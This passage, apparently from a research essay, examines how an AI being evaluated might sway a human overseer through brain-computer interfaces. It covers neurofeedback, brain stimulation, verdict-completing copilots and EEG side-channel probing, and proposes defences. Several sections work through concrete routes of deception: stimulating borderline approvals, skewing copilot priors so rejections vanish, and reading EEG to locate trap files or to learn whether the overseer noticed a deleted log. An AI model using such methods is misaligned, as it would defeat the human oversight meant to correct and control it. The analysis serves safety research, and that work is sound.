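The reward is the least obvious part, because no employer would pay an overseer for producing a certain brain pattern. But an AI can make her work more or less pleasant. Suppose it gave her a short, clear answer after the decoder detected confidence, and a long, tangled one after it detected doubt. She would get a small reward each time she felt sure, and would probably attribute the difference between the answers to the difficulty of the questions. An AI could learn to do this if confident overseers approved more of its work. There is no evidence yet that such rewards are strong enough to train a brain pattern.

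So "read-only" describes the hardware, but an overseer's safety depends on where the recordings go. The AI cannot run decoded neurofeedback on her if it receives neither the recordings nor anything calculated from them, including a training reward. If it receives either and also controls her screen, it has the closed loop that the method requires.

The largest gap in the evidence is between liking a face and judging whether an AI is safe. Participants in the face experiment had six seconds to decide how much they liked a neutral face, with no reason to prefer one face to another and no correct answer to find. An overseer can run a program, look for evidence against her first impression and explain her decision to a colleague, any of which could help her correct a feeling that neurofeedback has trained into her.

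The training also changed people's preferences only for the faces they saw during it. An overseer usually judges new work, so an AI would gain little by changing her preference for one particular answer. Changing her confidence could be more useful, because the dot experiment changed people's confidence across a series of new trials. Confidence might also affect whether she checks the work at all, since someone who already feels sure that a program is sound has less reason to run it. To test this, researchers could train experienced programmers towards high or low confidence while they review code, then count the tests they run on new programs with hidden flaws.

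## Changing judgements by stimulating the brain

Decoded neurofeedback takes hundreds of training trials, but stimulation requires no learning. Researchers have measured how much stimulation can shift a monkey's simple decisions. Experiments on people are cruder, but some test judgements closer to an overseer's, such as whether an act was wrong.

### Electrical current as added evidence

In the monkey experiments, a monkey watches dots on a screen. Some dots move together in one direction while the rest move at random, and the percentage that move together is called the coherence. At 50% coherence the direction is obvious, and at 3% the monkey can do little better than guess. The monkey reports the direction by looking towards one of two targets, and gets a drink if it is right.

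In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) describe stimulating area MT during this task. More than 90% of the neurons in this visual region respond to motion in a particular direction, and neighbouring neurons tend to share a preferred direction. The researchers recorded from each site to find its preferred direction, then showed dots moving either that way or the opposite way. On a random half of the trials, they applied a 10-microamp current for as long as the dots were visible.

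They tested 62 sites in three monkeys. The current significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 sites, and at 29 of these it pushed them towards the stimulated neurons' preferred direction. The effect was as large as if another 7.7% of the dots had moved that way at one site, and another 20.1% at a second site.

A logistic model describes the effect as evidence added to what the monkey sees:

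P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C + d)))

P is the probability that the monkey reports the preferred direction. C is the coherence in percentage points, with a minus sign when the dots move the opposite way. The constant k measures how sensitive the monkey is to motion, and d is the added coherence that would have the same effect as the current. Suppose k is 0.15 and d is 8. With no coherent motion and no current, the monkey chooses each direction half the time. Turning on the current raises k(C + d) from 0 to 1.2 and P from 50% to 77%.

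| Real motion, C (points) | P without current | P with current |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| −20 | 5% | 14% |
| −8 | 23% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 77% |
| 20 | 95% | 99% |

The current multiplies the odds by 3.3 in every row, but it changes many decisions only where the real evidence is weak. If an overseer's judgement worked the same way, stimulation towards approval would seldom get obviously dangerous work approved, but it would get many borderline cases through. An AI that hid its flaws well would produce more borderline cases, so deception and stimulation would reinforce each other.

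The effect depends on stimulating the right neurons. Newsome's team found two sites 250 micrometres apart with opposite preferred directions, and stimulating them pushed the monkey's choices in opposite directions. The effect shrank or vanished when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered. In their review *Playing the electric light orchestra*, Cicmil and Krug (2015) report that raising the current to 80 microamps removed the bias and made the monkeys worse at the task.

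Other researchers have used the method to bias judgements of depth, of the monkey's own heading, and of whether a picture shows a face. But neurons that carry information relevant to a judgement do not always influence it. Some MT neurons distinguish small differences in depth well enough to account for a monkey's performance, yet stimulating MT biased only judgements of large differences. So even if an AI found neurons whose activity predicted an overseer's approval, stimulating them might not make her approve.

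### Confidence changes with the choice

*Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision* (Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues, 2014) tested whether an artificially altered judgement at least feels uncertain, as an overseer might hope. The study used two monkeys and 63 stimulation sites in MT and a neighbouring area. On half the trials, a third target appeared after the dots had gone. Choosing it guaranteed a drink 64% to 82% as large as the one for a correct answer. A wrong answer brought no drink and a wait of five or six seconds, so an unsure monkey did better to take the safe option.

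The monkeys took the safe option less often when the current favoured the direction the dots were moving and more often when it favoured the opposite direction, much as they would if the motion had become stronger or weaker. They did not take it more often overall when the current was on. The more the current shifted choices at a site, the more it shifted confidence (r = 0.87). In separate sessions, the researchers left the current off and added real motion to the dots, with largely the same result. The main difference was that the current also added a little noise, which made the monkeys about 17% less sensitive to motion.

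The monkeys could report when they were less confident. At eight sites, the researchers raised the current to 75 microamps, and it spread to neurons with other preferred directions. Accuracy fell, and the monkeys took the safe option on 49% of trials instead of 45%.

Suppose the dots move left with a coherence of 4 points while the current has the same effect as 8 points of rightward motion. The monkey behaves as if the dots were moving right at 4 points. With k at 0.15, it chooses right 65% of the time instead of 35%, and it is about as confident as it would be if that motion were real. An organisation that sent an overseer's uncertain verdicts to a colleague for review would catch few extra mistakes of this kind, because the overseer's confidence would match the altered evidence.

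Looking for longer could increase errors while the current is on. Fetsch and colleagues explain their results with a model in which the brain adds up noisy evidence over time, and the current adds to that total for as long as it lasts. If a longer look doubled k to 0.3, the monkey's errors would fall from 35% to 23% without the current but rise from 65% to 77% with it, because the monkey would have accumulated more evidence for the wrong answer. If the same held for an overseer, a second look would help only if the stimulator was off.

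### Would an overseer notice?

The monkeys would have earned more by correcting for the current only when it was on. Instead, they shifted all their choices slightly against the stimulated direction, which reduced the errors that the current caused but added errors on trials without it. Fetsch and colleagues could not rule out that the monkeys detected the current.

The same habit in an overseer could mislead an auditor. Suppose half of her cases come with stimulation worth 8 points towards approval, and she compensates by leaning 4 points towards rejection in every case, stimulated or not. She then approves 65% of evenly balanced cases with stimulation and 35% of those without. Her overall approval rate is 50%, the same as it would be without interference. An AI that chose which cases came with stimulation would still benefit. The monkeys learned after every trial whether they had been right,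 but an overseer often never finds out, so she might not compensate at all.

Training might help people detect the stimulation. According to Cicmil and Krug, monkeys can learn to detect currents of about 6 to 11 microamps in visual areas beyond the primary visual cortex, depending on the area, but they need thousands of trials. Currents of that size were enough to bias choices in the dot task. In one experiment on the primary visual cortex, as monkeys got better at detecting current at a site, they got worse at seeing real objects in the matching part of the visual field. Retraining on the visual task restored their sight there, but they became less sensitive to the current again.

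The brain may also adjust without any training. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues later gave MT neurons a light-sensitive protein and silenced them with a red laser (*Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*). Where the laser suppressed activity strongly, it shifted choices by the equivalent of only 2.1 points of coherence and confidence by 2.9. The effect weakened over tens of minutes and largely disappeared when the dots stayed on for more than 350 milliseconds. This is encouraging, but it may not extend to electrical stimulation, which changed choices in the 1990 experiment even though the dots were visible for one or two seconds.

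Higher stakes may also offer some protection. *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions* (Cicmil, Cumming and colleagues, 2015) found that stimulation shifted monkeys' choices less when a larger reward was available. Overseers might therefore be harder to influence on decisions they know to be important, though the monkeys were working for juice, a much smaller stake than the consequences of releasing an AI.

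These monkeys had learned to answer one question with two possible answers, and nobody could ask them what they experienced. The experimenters also knew where to put the electrode, because neurons that respond most strongly to the same direction sit together and a brief recording identifies them. No known cluster of neurons represents the judgement "this action is safe". Such a judgement may depend on activity spread across many regions, which a single electrode could not select.

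### Moral judgement and trust in people

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a coil on the scalp to induce currents in the brain beneath it, so researchers can use it on healthy volunteers. In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation* (2010), Young, Camprodon and colleagues applied TMS to a region involved in working out what other people believe and intend. Participants then judged failed attempts to hurt someone to be more permissible.

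Failed attempts at harm matter for oversight. If an AI agent tries to delete an audit log and the command fails, it has done no damage, and only its aim counts against it. An overseer who gave less weight to aims would judge the agent more leniently, even though its behaviour ought to alarm her. However, Young's team asked about people's actions, and overseers may reason differently about software.

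Later experiments partly support the TMS result. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, passed a weak direct current through the scalp over this region on both sides of the head. According to the review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, current meant to excite the left side and inhibit the right reduced blame for attempted harms, as TMS had. Reversing the current instead increased blame for successful harms. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, note that stimulation sometimes affects judgements mainly of attempted harms and sometimes mainly of accidental ones, and suggest that differences in task and method may explain this.

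The timing of stimulation also seems to matter. Jeurissen, Sack and colleagues (2014), in *TMS affects moral judgment, showing the role of DLPFC and TPJ*, delivered three magnetic pulses at one of four moments while people considered moral dilemmas. Pulses to the right temporoparietal junction 2.5 seconds into the decision made people less willing to choose the greater good in impersonal dilemmas. Pulses to a region at the front of the brain had the same effect in personal dilemmas. Four moments, two regions and two kinds of dilemma allow 16 comparisons, so an exact replication would be valuable.

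Another result in the same review might be more useful to an AI seeking approval. Fifteen minutes of direct current over the right orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, increased the amount people gave in a trust game by 15%. Stimulation could also help an overseer, since it improved people's detection of lies by 6.8% in a different experiment. Researchers chose the settings in advance in both experiments. If the AI under evaluation chose them, it would have strong reason to prefer stimulation that increases trust.

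TMS can also change a person's confidence in an answer without changing the answer. In *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*, Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues (2015) had people make visual judgements and stimulated the part of the premotor cortex that prepares the movement for the response they had not chosen. Their confidence in correct answers fell, but their accuracy did not change. This resembles the neurofeedback result of Cortese and colleagues and differs from the monkey result, in which the current changed confidence by altering the visual evidence itself. A person's confidence therefore depends on more than the evidence, and stimulation can change it in more than one way.

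### Deep brain stimulation and hasty decisions

Surgeons often treat Parkinson's disease by placing electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. One theory is that this structure slows a person down when she faces a difficult choice, giving her time to weigh the options. In a 2007 experiment described in *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, Frank and colleagues had people choose between symbols with different chances of a reward. Healthy older people, patients who had not had the surgery, and patients with their stimulators off all slowed down when the chances were close, such as 80% against 70%. With their stimulators on, the same patients made these hard choices faster than easy ones.

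Stimulation of this kind adds no evidence for either answer. It appears to lower the amount of evidence a person requires before committing herself. Suppose an overseer gathers small pieces of evidence and stops when she reaches a probability p of being right. If she has no initial preference and the evidence is equally informative in both directions, the average time she takes is proportional to

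(2p − 1) × ln(p / (1 − p))

If stimulation lowered p from 95% to 80%, she would take about 31% as long to decide and make four times as many mistakes. Constant stimulation would make her less accurate without favouring the AI. But if the AI could switch the stimulation on only when presenting flawed work, she would accept 20% of that work instead of 5%, and would judge the rest as carefully as before.

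It is uncertain how often stimulation makes patients hasty. The review *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* concludes that it can lead to poor choices by shortening deliberation, yet impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, become less common after the surgery. *In Parkinson's disease dopaminergic medication and deep brain stimulation* tested 20 patients and found that stimulation combined with medication made their movements more impulsive, but did not change how much evidence they gathered in a task in which they drew beads before deciding. *No Effect of Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation on Intertemporal Decision-Making* (Seinstra, Wojtecki and colleagues, 2016) found no effect on 40 patients' choices between sooner and later rewards.

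In *Decisional impulsivity and the associative-limbic subthalamic nucleus in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, Voon, Droux and colleagues (2016) did find that stimulation made people decide on less evidence. Their patients had a different disorder, and their electrodes were in parts of the nucleus linked to thought and emotion. Differences in the disorder, the task, or a few millimetres of electrode placement could explain some of the disagreement. None of these patients was a healthy overseer, and doctors had adjusted their stimulators to relieve symptoms, not to influence decisions.

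### Artificial intentions

Electrical stimulation during brain surgery can also produce something that feels like a decision to act. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* recounts that when Fried and colleagues applied low currents to the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, patients reported an urge to move a specific part of the body, and that a higher current at the same point made the corresponding muscles contract. In 2009 Desmurget and colleagues reported that stimulation further back, in the parietal cortex, also made patients feel an intention to move. *Neuropsychology of the parietal lobe* notes that stimulating the right inferior parietal cortex can create a desire to move.

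A wish to move a hand is very different from a wish to approve a dangerous program, but the difference would matter less if an overseer gave her verdicts through an implant that decodes intended movements. If imagining a movement of the right hand meant "approve", a stimulator that produced the intention to move that hand could enter a verdict, provided the decoder picked up the artificial intention as it would a natural one. The overseer might even experience the approval as her own. No one has reported testing such a combination, but a device that both records and stimulates would contain the necessary parts.

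### Ultrasound and learning from rewards

Focused ultrasound can reach deep regions of the brain without surgery. Merge Labs plans to use it, so its effects on decisions are especially relevant to a future overseer.

*Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity* (Yaakub, Eraifej and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative human experiment so far. The researchers aimed ultrasound at the left nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region that helps people learn from rewards. On separate days, each of 26 healthy adults received ultrasound to this region, ultrasound to a comparison region, and a sham treatment that reproduced the sound of the device. The ultrasound lasted only 80 seconds, and participants then spent about an hour in a scanner, where they made 320 choices between symbols. They had to learn which symbol was most likely to give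 a reward, and the best one changed every 25 trials.

After stimulation of the nucleus accumbens, rewards more strongly influenced whether participants chose the same symbol again. The effect was 0.53 standard deviations larger than after sham stimulation and 0.69 larger than after stimulation of the other region. Participants were more likely to pick the best symbol by the end of each 25-trial period, but they also repeated poor choices more often when those had happened to be rewarded. They learned faster from rewards but not from failures. They told the researchers afterwards that they had noticed no difference between the sessions.

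An overseer also learns from experience how far to trust an AI. As an illustration, let T be her trust on a scale from 0 to 1, and let each success move it a fraction α of the way to 1:

new T = T + α(1 − T)

Three good answers raise T from 0.5 to 0.83 if α is 0.3, and to 0.89 if α is 0.4. If ultrasound increased α for successes and left her response to failures unchanged, the AI could build up trust with easy tasks and benefit from it on a hard one. Yaakub's team did not test trust in an AI. Their participants chose between symbols, which doesn't require understanding why one of them is rewarded.

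The delay would complicate an investigation. The researchers tested participants roughly 15 to 48 minutes after the ultrasound, and the effect was clearest at 28 and 35 minutes. An auditor who checked only whether the device was active at the moment of a suspicious verdict would miss the earlier stimulation. The slow effect would also make it hard for an AI to influence one verdict without affecting the next, though the AI could choose what work to present in the hour after stimulation.

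The result needs replication because the overall difference between the three conditions was only just significant (p = 0.042) and the researchers had not predicted whether ultrasound would strengthen or weaken learning from rewards. The effect may also vary widely between people. With an average effect of 0.53 standard deviations, about 30% of people would show a change in the opposite direction if the changes follow a normal distribution, partly because of chance fluctuations in their behaviour.

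Clinical evidence is even more limited. *Focused ultrasound neuromodulation for psychiatric disorders*, a 2026 review, describes a pilot study in which four people being treated for addiction received ultrasound to the nucleus accumbens on both sides. The two who received the higher dose had much weaker cravings during the treatment and for the next 24 hours. After 90 days, all four still had weaker cravings than at the start, but they were also receiving other treatment, and no separate group received only sham ultrasound. *Depression in neurodegenerative disease* reports a trial with 19 people in which ultrasound to another region improved symptoms of depression after one day but not after seven. Changes in craving or mood could affect an overseer's work, but they do not control what she concludes.

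### The difference between a verdict and a belief

Researchers have biased yes-or-no answers in simple tasks, but none has implanted a belief. An overseer who believed that a program was safe would press "approve", but she would also be willing to run it on her own computer, could give reasons for her view, and would know what evidence might change her mind. Her belief would remain after the stimulation stopped. By contrast, applying current to area MT has the same effect on a monkey as adding a little motion to one patch of its visual field for a second or two.

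Even simple sensations are hard to control. In one study that Cicmil and Krug review, stimulation at two-thirds of the sites that respond to faces made patients either see faces or briefly lose the ability to name familiar ones. In another study, stimulating a well-known face region produced either nothing or a plain spot of light. If surgeons cannot reliably make a patient see a face, they cannot make her believe a particular claim about an AI system.

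Getting a false approval would require much less control over the overseer than the takeover that niplav fears. The AI would have to find, by experiment, an electrode that made her more likely to approve. Suppose stimulating one electrode raised her approval of borderline work from 50% to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, the AI would need about 49 borderline decisions with the current and another 49 without it. At 120 decisions an hour, that would take 49 minutes. Testing 100 electrodes this way would take about 82 hours, or two working weeks, and would probably detect an electrode with such an effect if there was one.

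Even with the same overseer, the AI might have to repeat its search for each new kind of judgement, since stimulating a site that sways one decision can have no effect on a similar one. An AI under evaluation usually learns the overseer's verdicts, directly or through its training reward, so to block this search, an overseer with a neural link would most need to keep the AI from choosing the pulses.

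## AI that completes what an implant user says or does

An AI that helps turn an overseer's brain signals into a recorded verdict can change that verdict without affecting her brain. Signals from headsets and implants are noisy and slow, so developers use AI to infer what a person is trying to say or do and complete it for them. Existing systems do this for speech and movement.

### Brad Smith and Grok

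Brad Smith has ALS and cannot speak. He was the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, and MIT Technology Review reported in May 2025 that he was using the chatbot Grok to help him hold conversations. The implant itself decodes only movements. Smith moves a cursor by thinking about moving his tongue, and clicks by thinking about clenching his jaw. He can type this way, but too slowly to keep up with people who are talking. An app therefore listens to the conversation and has Grok draft several replies. Smith clicks on one, and a synthetic copy of his old voice speaks it. With this help he can talk at a typical conversational speed, according to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?*

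When a friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loved horses, Smith chose a draft that suggested a bouquet of carrots. Grok supplied both the joke and the wording. If the app offers four drafts, his click carries at most two bits of information. A 20-word reply he typed himself would carry about 120 bits, at one bit per character.

That trade-off is a good one in conversation, where the alternative is often silence, but it would be worse for an overseer. Suppose she wants to report that an AI agent passed its tests by deleting the ones it had failed, and the app drafts "Looks good", "Approve with minor comments" and "Please tidy the code first". She can choose any of the three, but none mentions the deleted tests, and writing her own answer would take minutes.

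Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, expects a chatbot that mediates everything a person says to have an outsized influence on what they end up saying, and eventually on how they think. An experiment with ordinary keyboards supports her. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant configured to favour one side. These participants' posts leaned towards that side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards, although they could see every suggestion and were free to ignore it.

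### A copilot that infers the target

Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) built AI "copilots" that complete movements. In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested them on three healthy people and a man with paralysed legs, all wearing EEG caps. The man moved a cursor left or right by trying to move the leg on that side, up by trying to move both legs, and down by keeping still. He had to bring the cursor to one of eight targets arranged in a circle and hold it there for half a second.

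The cursor copilot received the cursor's position and the decoder's velocity estimate, but not the EEG itself. It assigned a probability to each of nine possible targets, the eight in the circle and the centre. Each target then attracted the cursor like an electric charge, and more probable targets attracted it more strongly. The researchers had trained the copilot in simulation by rewarding it for moving the cursor towards the right target.

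With the copilot, the healthy participants hit 2.26 times as many targets per minute and the paralysed man 4.33 times as many. The published paper revised these gains to 2.1 and 3.9, according to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The improvement came mostly at the end of the movement, which the AI completed after the person had set the direction. The median time between first touching a target and settling on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05, while the time to first reach the target did not change significantly.

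A second copilot controlled a robot arm. It used a camera to find coloured blocks and the crosses where they belonged, and grasped a block once the person had steered the arm within 2.54 centimetres of it. Without a copilot, participants had to hold the arm in place for four seconds to attempt a grasp. According to the supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), the paralysed man put a named block on a named cross in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it. The healthy participants' combined successes rose from 25 to 63 out of 80. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that in a longer task, the paralysed man moved four blocks to their assigned places in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish without it.

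These large benefits depend on the copilot inferring the right goal. It did so in every successful cursor trial, and Lee and colleagues point out that the person would never have reached the right target otherwise. The right goal must also be on the copilot's list of possible goals. If a copilot for verdicts could choose only between "approve" and "reject", it would pull an overseer towards one of them even when she wanted to stop the test and call a colleague.

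Lee's team acknowledges that sharing control can reduce a user's autonomy. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that a highly autonomous robot can outperform direct brain control, but that users still preferred more control. *DiSCo* presents a copilot for simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, with settings that let designers balance expert behaviour, the user's intent and perceived responsiveness. Since perceived responsiveness and intent are separate considerations, a system might feel responsive to an overseer without closely following her intent.

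### When the prediction outweighs the signal

Suppose a copilot completes verdicts instead of cursor movements. The decoder is 70% certain that an overseer intends to reject an action, a figure that treats both verdicts as equally likely beforehand. The copilot has its own estimate, made before it receives any signal from her, and this prior favours approval by 4 to 1. Bayes' rule combines the two:

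odds of approval = 4 × (0.3 / 0.7) = 1.71 to 1

That is a probability of about 63%, so the system enters "approve", although the signal from her brain pointed to "reject".

The copilot can erase an overseer's rejections even if its prior is accurate and its arithmetic is correct. Suppose an overseer intends to approve 800 of 1,000 actions and reject 200, and the decoder reads her correctly 70% of the time. On its own, the decoder would record 700 of her verdicts correctly. With the copilot, the prior that she will approve outweighs every "reject" reading, so the system enters 1,000 approvals, 800 of which match what she intended. The record is more accurate overall, but it contains none of her 200 rejections, 140 of which the decoder alone would have preserved. The organisation would get the same record by approving every action without consulting her.

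Developers could avoid this by having the system keep reading until it is 90% sure. If the decoder's errors are independent, the system would need three matching readings for either verdict without a prior. With the 4-to-1 prior, one "approve" reading is enough, but a rejection takes five "reject" readings in a row, and a tired overseer might give in before then.

The bias could also grow. If the copilot had learned its prior from 1,000 genuine verdicts, 800 of them approvals, adding the 1,000 completed approvals to its data would raise its estimate of her approval rate from 80% to 90%. The decoder would then have to assign a rejection a probability above 90% to outweigh the prior.

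All this can happen even when the copilot has no stake in the outcome. If the AI under evaluation makes the predictions, it can skew them towards approval for the work it is trying to get approved. The overseer then loses her independence, even if her own judgement is sound, because her recorded verdict is partly the AI's prediction of what she would say. An attacker could achieve the same result by forging the output, but here every component works as designed.

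Using a separate copy of the AI as the copilot might not help. If training has made the model overrate its own kind of work, the copy will probably overrate it too and predict that a sensible overseer would approve. A simpler program that predicted the overseer's verdicts from her past decisions would be safer in this respect, but it would still erase rejections.

### Decoding an intention before the person is aware of it

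A system can also act before a person feels they have decided. Nancy Smith played the piano before she was paralysed from the neck down. In a trial led by Richard Andersen at the California Institute of Technology, she imagined playing an on-screen keyboard, and her implants turned her brain activity into simple tunes. She said the keys seemed to "hit themselves", without any thought from her. Andersen told Scientific American that the system detected her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to.

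Most implants of this kind record only from the motor cortex. Nancy Smith was among the first volunteers with a second implant in the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in planning, reasoning and attention. Andersen's team has also recorded from the parietal cortex of someone playing blackjack. Some neurons responded to the value of the cards, others to the running total, and some became active when the player decided whether to take another card. Deciding whether to take a card is much simpler than deciding whether an AI system is safe, but both involve weighing evidence.

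The implant company Synchron has found something similar in unpublished work. Using AI, its researchers can decode an error signal just before a user selects the wrong item on a screen, and slightly before the user is aware of the mistake. Tom Oxley, the chief executive, says correcting these errors automatically would make the system faster but would also mean acting on the user's behalf.

A system that acts on an early signal of an overseer's intention might act before she changes her mind. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues had people press a pedal while a computer tried to predict the movement from their EEG and flashed a stop signal. People could still cancel the movement until about 200 milliseconds before it began. A system that acted earlier than that would carry out intentions that a person could still withdraw. Judgements about an AI's work can take minutes, so an overseer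 has far longer to reverse her first inclination.

It is unclear how much of this anyone will be able to decode. Maryam Shanechi, an engineer at the University of Southern California who builds AI models of brain activity, stresses that training data limit what an interface can detect and are hard to obtain.

### Would the overseer notice?

Experiments on "choice blindness" suggest that people are worse than they expect at noticing when their choice has been changed, so an overseer might not object to a wrong verdict. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead.

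Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even when counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. In the other trials, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had chosen wore none.

Preferences between faces are a matter of taste, and the two faces in a pair could look alike. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested something closer to a considered judgement. They gave 160 people a questionnaire on moral questions and secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after people had rated them. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original answer.

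An overseer checking for errors would probably notice if "reject" had turned into "approve" on a plain screen. Longer texts are more worrying. If a copilot expanded her one-word verdict into a paragraph of reasons, she might find the paragraph sensible, sign it, and defend it to a colleague the next day.

An AI copilot's help may feel like the implant user's own skill, so she may not sense that an action was not hers. Psychologists call the feeling of having caused an action the sense of agency, and in 2015 Nathan Evans and colleagues studied it in people using an EEG interface. The researchers sometimes altered the movement on the screen so that it no longer matched the decoded brain activity. This usually weakened people's sense of agency. But when the alteration corrected a movement they were controlling badly, their sense of agency could be high, and it could increase with the size of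 the correction.

Nancy Smith, by contrast, intended the notes but did not feel that she was playing them. Together the two cases suggest that an interface user cannot rely on the feeling "that wasn't me" to detect a computer's interference, since it may be absent when a computer has changed the action and present when the action is what the person intended. An overseer whose system routinely acted a little ahead of her would get so many false alarms that she would have good reason to ignore the feeling. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, asks whether people who hand over some control will find the resulting actions alien or will "just begin to feel that that was what they wanted in the first place".

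### Confirmation and its cost

The best reply to these worries is that an interface can show its guess and wait for the user to approve it. Brad Smith, for example, reads Grok's drafts before he picks one. In *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents working with brain signals should state how confident they are and ask for clarification when a signal is ambiguous.

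The extra time needed may be modest. Suppose the copilot in the earlier example asks the overseer whenever the decoder and the prior disagree. It would ask about 380 of the 1,000 decisions, including 140 real rejections and 240 approvals that the decoder had misread as rejections. The paralysed man in the UCLA study took a median of about ten seconds to reach a target without the copilot. If the overseer took that long to answer each question, the questions would add 63 minutes to a little over eight hours of work, at 30 seconds a decision. The other 60 rejections would still be recorded as approvals, because the decoder had misread them and so agreed with the prior. Asking about every decision could catch those as well, and would add about two and three-quarter hours to the work.

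Fatigue is a bigger problem than the time spent checking, because someone who has confirmed 300 correct guesses may confirm the next one without reading it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the objection that constantly checking an AI's output is mentally tiring and slows the interaction, and that a plausible error may take several rounds of clarification to correct because the person can send so little through the interface.

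A confirmation step also fails if the same copilot completes it, because a cursor that drifts towards "approve" when the AI expects approval will also drift towards "confirm". The copilot should therefore be off while the overseer gives her verdict, even if it helps her to open files and scroll through the work. Without the copilot, the paralysed man would hit targets at about a quarter of the rate, but a verdict needs only one target, and making "approve" and "reject" large and far apart would make up some of the loss. An overseer who can use her hands could press a key instead, so turning the copilot off would not slow her verdict.

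Researchers could run the choice blindness experiment on overseers to measure how well a visible verdict protects them. In practice cases, the overseer would press a key to choose a verdict, the interface would sometimes enter the opposite, and the researchers would count how often she corrected it. They would need to repeat the test after weeks of accurate completions, when she had come to trust the system, and to compare one-word verdicts with written reasons.

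## Attacks on recordings, decoders and implants

An AI copilot can enter the wrong verdict even when it works as designed. Security researchers have also studied deliberate attacks on neural interfaces. They have extracted private information from volunteers' brain recordings and, in tests on stored recordings, made decoders report things the people recorded did not intend. Their knowledge of attacks on brain stimulators comes mostly from simulations and from attacks on other kinds of implant.

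### Recordings: finding out what a person recognises

When someone sees a rare item that matters to her, such as her own name in a list of strangers' names, the voltage at her scalp peaks about 300 milliseconds later, a response called the P300. In *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Martinovic, Davies and colleagues (2012) used the P300 to narrow down facts that people had not told them.

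Researchers tested 28 computer science students who wore a consumer gaming headset. Each student first counted how often a digit appeared on a screen, which gave them examples of that student's P300 response. In six further experiments of about 90 seconds each, numbers, words or pictures flashed up in random order. A program then ranked the items by how closely the brain's response to each resembled a P300.

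The top-ranked month was the student's month of birth in almost 60% of cases, compared with 8% by chance. The top guess for the first digit of a PIN that the student had memorised for the experiment was right about 20% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Martinovic and colleagues also measured the attacker's uncertainty in bits. Twelve equally likely months amount to 3.6 bits, and the better of their two classifiers removed 43% of that, leaving 2.0 bits, which is equivalent to a choice between about four months.

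Across the six experiments, that classifier reduced the uncertainty by roughly 15% to 40%. This measure slightly overstates the attack's success, because in a sample of 28 people pure guessing would appear to reduce the uncertainty by about 7% or 8%. The other classifier's weakest results were around that level.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. The students followed instructions, and before the months appeared, a message on the screen asked when they were born. An early attempt to identify their banks from logos failed because the students recognised all the logos. Lange, Massart and colleagues later confirmed in *Side-Channel Attacks Against the Human Brain* that an attacker had a high probability of recovering part of a PIN from EEG, but found that recovering all of it was still difficult.

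Most people would grow suspicious of a program that flashed bank cards at them for 90 seconds, so Frank, Hwu and colleagues (2013), in *Using EEG-Based BCI Devices to Subliminally Probe for Private Information*, hid pictures in a Charlie Chaplin film. While 27 students watched the film for 15 minutes, a face appeared in a corner of the screen for 13.3 milliseconds every five seconds. One face in four was a portrait of Barack Obama, then the US president, and the rest were an unrecognizable blurred face. A decoder trained on a counting task compared the students' responses to the portrait, the blurred face and frames with no added picture. It ranked the portrait first for 18 of the 27 students, compared with the nine expected from guessing.

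The pictures were not very well hidden. Of the 23 students whose answers the researchers recorded, only five had noticed nothing odd, and seven had recognised Obama. The decoder worked about equally well whether or not students had noticed something. A more serious problem is that the decoder may have detected differences between the pictures rather than recognition, because the portrait was sharper than the unknown face, appeared less often and was always in the same corner. The researchers could have tested for this by showing the same portrait to people who did not know the man in it.

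An AI could use such responses to find out what its overseer knows. Evaluators sometimes plant a trap, such as a file that the AI should not open. If the AI listed the files in a folder and received the overseer's response to each name, the strongest response might reveal which file was the trap. The AI could then leave that file alone and misbehave elsewhere.

It could also find out what she has missed. Suppose an AI has deleted a log and thinks there is an even chance that the overseer knows. The decoder signals recognition 70% of the time when she knows about something and 30% of the time when she doesn't. The AI includes the log's name in three long lists and gets no signal from any of them. If the decoder's errors are independent, the odds that she doesn't know are

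(0.7 / 0.3)³ = 12.7 to 1

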